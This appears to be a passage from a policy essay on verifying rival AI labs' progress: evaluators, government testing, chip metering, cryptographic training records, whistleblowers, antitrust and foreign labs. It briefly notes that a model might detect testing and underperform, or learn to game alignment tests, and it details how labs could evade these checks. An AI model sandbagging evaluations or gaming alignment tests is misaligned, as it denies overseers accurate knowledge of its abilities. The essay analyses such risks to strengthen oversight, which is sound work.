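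A commitment to stand down also changes what a rival can gain by bluffing. When Khrushchev exaggerated the size of his missile force, the Americans built more missiles of their own, but if OpenAI believed a rival lab's exaggerated claims of progress, it could end up helping that lab.

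## Ways to verify a rival's progress

A lab that makes way for a rival because of a bluff, or slows down for one that secretly carries on, makes things worse by keeping its promise. Verification means checking a lab's statements by means that don't depend on trusting the lab. OpenAI or Anthropic might want to verify three things about a rival:

- how capable its best model is, whether or not the public can use it
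- how carefully it handles that model
- whether it has stopped, if it promised to stop

A model's abilities, its security against theft, and whether the lab is still training each need separate evidence. An evaluator could measure a model's abilities in a few weeks without learning whether a thief could copy it. Idle chips are good evidence that a lab has stopped training, but they don't show what its finished models can do.

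| Method | What it can check | Access it needs | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Capability, some safeguards | The model, preferably before release | In use at several labs |
| Evaluators inside the lab | All three, in principle | Internal tools, documents and staff | At Anthropic since October |
| Government testing | Capabilities that affect national security | Models before release | Voluntary |
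| Metering of chips | Whether large training runs have stopped | Data centres or the chips themselves | No frontier lab is known to share readings with a verifier |
| Cryptographic records | What went into a training run | Saved copies of the model, data and code | Research only |
| Whistleblowing | Anything that staff know | Staff who can speak safely | Partial legal protection |

### Outside evaluators

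Evaluators such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute test models that developers share with them. They can measure a lab's capabilities much better than its competitors can, because they sometimes get a model before its release or with some safeguards switched off.

A lab could mislead outside evaluators by giving them a model to test that isn't its best. The model might also detect that it is being tested and perform below its ability. Evaluators are harder to fool if they can train the model further, read its reasoning and see a list of the lab's other models, but the lab decides whether to allow any of this.

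A lab may also look for a lenient evaluator. If three evaluators each have an independent 30% chance of passing a lab that should fail, a lab that can approach all three and publish only the best result will pass 66% of the time. Anthropic proposed a remedy in June as part of a framework for federal law. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, developers would have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, under a system that rates evaluators and assigns them to companies, and would face civil penalties for false statements. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York already require developers to publish safety frameworks and test results, but not to engage independent evaluators regularly.

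It is harder to check how careful a lab is, because there is often no precise claim to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, since companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. Good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to game them. "We have contained catastrophic risk" is too vague to audit, but an auditor could check a narrower claim, such as "nobody used this model for capability research in its first 14 days", by reading usage logs.

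Anthropic's policy requires outside review only of significantly redacted risk reports on highly capable models. Anthropic itself decides whether a model is highly capable, so if it wrongly decided that one was not, the policy would not require outside review. METR has reviewed several of the company's risk reports anyway. METR's doubts about the early warning threshold show why a review is most useful before the developer has classified its own model.

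### Evaluators inside the lab

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier lab give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He called this "the key step for *verifiability*" of any promise to slow down, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside some banks. The evaluators would check whether a lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them.

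Anthropic committed to independent evaluation without waiting for other labs. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work, and also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

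Press accounts differ on how freely the six evaluators can report. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, emphasises that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, while EconoTimes emphasises that it can require redactions. Both are right. Anthropic redacted evidence from the October assessment but not the main conclusions, and METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers can therefore tell how much they have to take on trust. They can't check whether METR interpreted the hidden evidence correctly, which matters because METR thought much of it had several plausible interpretations.

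Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time, and some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. METR itself disclosed those ties and said that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit.

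The most serious objection is that METR has no authority over Anthropic, which could end METR's access tomorrow, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. But rivals would notice if Anthropic did this and could draw their own conclusions. METR can therefore help rivals learn about Anthropic's progress, even though it can't stop Anthropic from doing anything.

A lab could evade embedded evaluators without expelling them by keeping a sensitive project out of the systems they use, and a team of six can't follow the work of thousands of people. Good security makes it easier to hide a project. Anthropic is moving its most sensitive models to restricted computing clusters, which should make theft harder, but evaluators without access to those clusters would see less than before.

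Anthropic's openness also doesn't help it keep its own promise. OpenAI can read METR's findings about Anthropic, but Anthropic needs evidence about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others to meet the conditions of its "in the lead" scenario. None of those companies is known to have given evaluators access on the same terms.

### Government testing

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tests frontier models for dangers such as hacking ability. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let it evaluate new models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic made agreements with its predecessor in 2024. On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order asking companies for early access to their models. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026)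 reports that the review is voluntary and lasts 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier version.

The center can test models from several competing labs before they go on sale, so it is well placed to compare them. But it has no duty to tell one lab about another, and outsiders don't know what it looks for. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (September 9, 2026), advocacy groups complained that the administration had kept the framework for these reviews confidential.

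Testing before release also misses models that a lab never intends to release. A lab that wanted to hide its progress could submit every product for testing on time and keep its best research model to itself. To learn about such models, the government would have to require labs to report models when they first use them internally.

The government has more power than METR to act on what it finds. In the summer it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks, and it made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Nolan, writing in Fortune, says the restrictions had few rules and little transparency. A lab might hesitate to be candid with a tester that can block its products without explaining why.

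### Metering chips

Meters in a data centre could help show whether a lab has stopped training. They can record how much power the chips use, how busy the chips are and how much data passes between them. Data centre operators already take such readings for billing and maintenance, but a verifier would need the lab's consent or legal authority to see them.

A reading for a whole site isn't precise enough. Take a secret training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size above which California law counts a model as a frontier model. An H100 running at 35% of its maximum speed performs about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so the run needs

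10²⁶ / (6 × 10¹⁹) = 1.67 million chip-days

Over 100 days, the run would take 16,700 chips. Anthropic was probably using the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025, so a lab of that size could do the run with 1.4% of its compute. A meter with a 2% error could miss the run.

Inspecting individual chips works much better. Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are working on. Inspectors then pick chips at random and ask the lab to account for the fingerprints. If 1.4% of chips took part in a secret run, the chance of picking at least one of them in n tries is

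1 − (1 − 0.014)ⁿ

Checking 213 chips out of more than a million would give a 95% chance of catching the run. The calculation assumes that the inspectors have a complete list of the lab's chips and that the lab can't alter the saved fingerprints. A lab could evade the check by training on chips that aren't on the list, perhaps rented through another company.

Meters also can't reliably distinguish one kind of work from another. During reinforcement learning, a model generates enormous amounts of text, which looks much like serving customers, so a lab could describe one as the other. Heavy traffic between chips would suggest training, but a lab could reduce that traffic if it accepted some loss of efficiency.

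The labs would also have to define "stopped". OpenAI's August pause covered reinforcement learning on models intended for release, and Anthropic has postponed pretraining. Either lab could keep running small experiments that make its next model far more efficient. Meters would be unlikely to detect these experiments, which matter most if a software-only singularity is possible.

### Cryptographic records of training

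A lab could also keep a record of each training run that it can't rewrite later. The method relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing the file even slightly changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the file. A check would go roughly like this:

1. The lab saves a copy of the model at regular points during training. It immediately sends an inspector the fingerprints of each copy and of the data and code used since the last one.
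2. After training, the inspector picks some of these stretches at random, and the lab hands over the files for them.
3. The inspector checks that the files match the fingerprints, repeats those stretches of training and sees whether the model comes out the same.

If a lab faked 5% of the stretches and the inspector repeated 60 stretches from the run, the chance of catching at least one fake would be 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. For a run divided into 1,000 stretches, the inspector would need only 6% of the original computing power.

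Repeating a training run rarely gives exactly the same numbers, because chips round off slightly differently. An inspector therefore has to allow small differences, and a dishonest lab might hide something in them. The inspector would also see the lab's data and code, which are among its most valuable secrets. Repeating the training on sealed computers at the lab, with only the verdict leaving the building, would reduce that exposure.

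A lab's records of a training run can show that the run happened as the lab describes, but not that it was the only one. To check for others, an inspector would also need an account of how much work the lab's chips did. If the recorded training runs, experiments and use by customers add up to 90% of that work, the lab has to explain the other 10%. No frontier lab is known to offer such records to outsiders.

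### Whistleblowers and OpenAI's dismissals

Employees can reveal things that meters and tests miss, such as a model the lab did not disclose. A lab can evade this check by telling few people about a project or by making staff afraid to talk.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power to act. Outside evaluators such as METR aren't on that list, so the Act probably doesn't protect staff who talk to them.

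In October such conversations became the subject of a dispute. On October 9 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, an Associated Press article from that month, reports both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

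Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still share something the rules forbid, and a company can enforce its rules more strictly against people whose message it dislikes. Outsiders would need to see the rules and the messages to judge. Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers and so is informed but not neutral, thinks the dismissals expose the dangers of self-policing (*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, 2026).

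Whoever is right, the dispute makes evaluators' findings about OpenAI harder to interpret. If staff become more cautious with METR, its reports will contain fewer problems even if nothing at the company has improved. A lab and its evaluator could prevent such disputes by agreeing in writing on what staff may discuss freely. Someone outside the company could then decide whether a disclosure had broken the rules.

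### A yes-or-no answer

A lab that wants to act on its promise may only need to learn whether a rival has passed an agreed threshold. It doesn't need to know everything an evaluator knows.

The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on a similar problem in the 1990s, when they wanted to confirm that sealed containers held plutonium from weapons without revealing the weapons' design. Their engineers built instruments that measured the contents but showed only a green or red light, depending on whether the plutonium met agreed limits. The prototypes worked, but the governments never put the system into use.

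Suppose OpenAI and a rival, Lab B, both trust an evaluator. They agree on a sealed set of research tasks, a passing score and a date. The evaluator gets access to Lab B's best internal model, tries to draw out its full abilities and tells OpenAI only "passed" or "not passed". OpenAI starts with a 20% estimate that the model is good enough. The evaluator is right 90% of the time whether or not the model is good enough, so "passed" has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, and "not passed" has a ratio of 1/9.

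| Evaluator's answer | Odds | Probability that Lab B is past the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.25 | 20% |
| Passed | 0.25 × 9 = 2.25 | 69% |
| Not passed | 0.25 / 9 = 0.028 | 3% |

A negative answer would be especially useful to Anthropic, which has to show that no competitor is close. If Anthropic had four rivals and gave each an independent 20% chance of having passed the threshold, the chance that none had passed it would be 41%. Four answers of "not passed" would raise that chance to 90%, and very little of the other evidence available to outsiders can raise it that much.

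The evaluator's 90% accuracy is the weakest assumption. For a model right at the threshold, its answer would be little better than chance. Lab B may also have reasons to cheat, either to pass if it wanted OpenAI's help or to hold its model back if it wanted Anthropic to delay. The evaluator would need a list of Lab B's training runs to be sure it was testing the lab's best model, so the test works best alongside meters or embedded staff.

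The labs should set the threshold for action below the level that worries them, because testing and deciding take time. Suppose both labs consider a time horizon of 200 hours dangerous, the evaluator tests every three months and a decision takes another month. Horizons now double every 3.6 months, so a model could improve by a factor of 2^(4/3.6), or about 2.2, before anyone acted. The threshold should therefore be about 93 hours. If progress speeds up, even that will be too high. A much lower threshold would allow more time but also trigger action against labs still far from anything dangerous.

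**Trade secrets.** A single pass-or-fail answer about Lab B's test score gives away very little. But if OpenAI could choose a new passing score each time, each answer could halve the range of possible scores, and five would narrow Lab B's score on a 100-point test to a range of about three points. To prevent this, the labs would have to fix one threshold and a timetable in advance. OpenAI would still learn, to within three months, when Lab B passed.

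The evaluator would still have to see the secrets Lab B withholds from OpenAI, so Lab B would have to trust it not to leak them. OpenAI would have no way to check an answer that only said "passed". One solution is for each lab to appoint one evaluator and for both evaluators to sign the answer.

News that a rival is close could also tempt a lab to cut corners. The evaluator could reduce that danger by answering only labs that have already committed to a specific action if the answer is "passed".

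### Competition law

Any arrangement of this kind has to comply with the Sherman Act. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that American courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms. But they normally condemn agreements to limit output without considering the reasons, and a coordinated pause is, in form, an agreement not to develop or release products.

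The risk depends on how the labs arrange the pause. *Coordinated Pausing* describes four versions, which Felstead's analysis helps to compare.

| Version | How it works | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure | Low |
| Agreement | The labs promise one another to pause in stated conditions | High |
| Shared auditor | Each lab signs a separate contract with one auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses | In between |
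| Legal duty | The law requires labs to test and to pause | Mostly disappears |

The shared auditor doesn't remove the risk, because one lab's failed test would still keep another lab's product off the market. Felstead points out that the commitment, notification, verification and penalties that make a pause work are also what a plaintiff would use to prove that an illegal agreement existed.

A court might not accept safety as a defence even if it weighed benefits against harms. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competing on price would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might treat catastrophic AI risks more sympathetically. But a lab's lawyers would have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits by state attorneys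 general, whom a friendly federal government can't restrain.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's promises probably carry less risk as long as each company acts alone. If Anthropic delays a model because its own policy requires it, there is no agreement to challenge. OpenAI's Charter carries more risk because its clause relies on agreements with the rival. The risk of the yes-or-no test is between the two. OpenAI would decide for itself what to do with the answer, but the two labs would have agreed to exchange at least a little information about their products.

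Congress could settle whether a pause would be lawful. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that a bipartisan bill from Senators Banks and Schiff would exempt labs that share information about threats. That exemption is narrow and probably wouldn't cover a pause. Mills also reports that critics fear big labs want safety rules partly to keep out smaller rivals. Felstead shares some of that concern and opposes a general exemption for AI labs. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission are reviewing their guidance on cooperation between competitors, and could say when they would consider a pause lawful.

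### What the labs have agreed and proposed

In 2026 the labs moved from asking for verification to promising some of it, but nobody can yet enforce the promises.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement dated July 28, had been signed by more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies by the next day, including Amodei, OpenAI's Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. The signatories say the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and ask the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that they did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The statement commits nobody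 to anything, but it is good evidence that senior people at competing labs consider the tools inadequate.

**The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 29.** OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed this short agreement with Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use.
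2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

All five frontier labs have promised some outside checking, which is more than they had jointly agreed to before. But the Accord created no new legal requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". The auditors would report to the board, so a rival would learn their findings only if the company chose to publish them. They would also check whether a lab's controls work, which shows how careful the lab is rather than how close it is to AGI.

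The signatories agreed to meet regularly to work on standards, and some were already talking to each other. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in mid-September that discussions with Anthropic and Google had been going on for several weeks.

**Amodei's proposals, November 30.** Amodei outlined a federal law for companies at or near the frontier, based on five principles. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, sets them out:

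- Labs would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release.
- The government or licensed testers would test models, and could block internal training as well as releases.
- Every frontier lab would have embedded evaluators.
- Labs would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Labs could not train or deploy models past certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

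These rules would close the biggest gap in government testing because they cover models that a lab doesn't release, but they aren't law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects AI legislation to have better prospects when Democrats take control of Congress in January, but says the White House may not welcome it.

Anthropic has started to follow a weaker version on its own, with a wait of 14 days instead of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law. It calls this and its other steps experiments, so it can drop them. METR's team could probably check the wait from usage logs, but it would need to look closely at what researchers were doing, because safety and security work is exempt. A project that makes models better at finding security flaws could easily make them better at programming too.

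On November 30, OpenAI explained that it has to make safety decisions without knowing what standards its rivals will follow. It wants labs to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence can be relative to people. A lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI suggests using log-perplexity to measure progress.

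Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI did not propose a level for the first limit, anyone to check compliance or any penalty for breaking the rules. OpenAI's June plan for federal law had already left similar gaps. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises that plan for spelling out how federal rules would override state laws in much more detail than the thresholds, the measurements or the bodies that would assess labs. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and shared rules for reporting incidents. Those would help, but someone other than the lab needs to take the measurements.

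OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals would fit together fairly well. Embedded evaluators could measure log-perplexity on a sealed test and check a lab's safeguards at each threshold. As of early December, OpenAI's plan does not include an inspector, and Anthropic's has no agreed numbers.

### Rivals abroad

Almost every method above requires a lab's consent or a government that can compel the lab to cooperate. An American lab that wants to check a Chinese one has neither. Parekh reports that Amodei thinks American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of China. Anthropic therefore has to consider Chinese labs when it decides whether it has a clear lead, but it has no METR team inside any of them.

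Amodei's September plan put coordination with authoritarian governments last, "to the extent this is possible". He wants the United States to seek agreement with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. The two governments have taken a first step by arranging a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline would help them manage an accident, but each side would choose what to report.

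The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that rules covering only democracies can't deal with risks on the scale Amodei describes. It proposes a United Nations process on verification that draws on arms control. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its existing AI talks with China to prepare verification measures now, so they are ready if both governments later want an agreement.

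Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have drafted a much more ambitious agreement. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and forbid dangerous research, but people would keep access to today's safe applications. Verification is central to the plan because the parties don't trust each other. Limits on research would be much harder to verify than limits on training, because a few people with modest computers can work on better algorithms, while large training runs need large data centres.

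Bitter rivals have accepted intrusive inspection before. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States stationed inspectors outside a Soviet missile factory for years, and the Soviet Union stationed inspectors outside one in Utah. AI models are harder to track than missiles because someone could copy a finished model onto a few drives and run it in another country. Inspectors would therefore have to keep track of chips as well as models.

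Without an agreement, outsiders can still photograph Chinese data centres by satellite, estimate chip supplies and test the open-weight models that Chinese companies publish. These methods do not reveal a capable model that a company has not released, and the satellite photos miss chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Verification may be easiest to start with those rented chips, because they are in countries where the United States has some influence. The cloud companies that own them could identify their customers and report very large training runs without access to Chinese labs.
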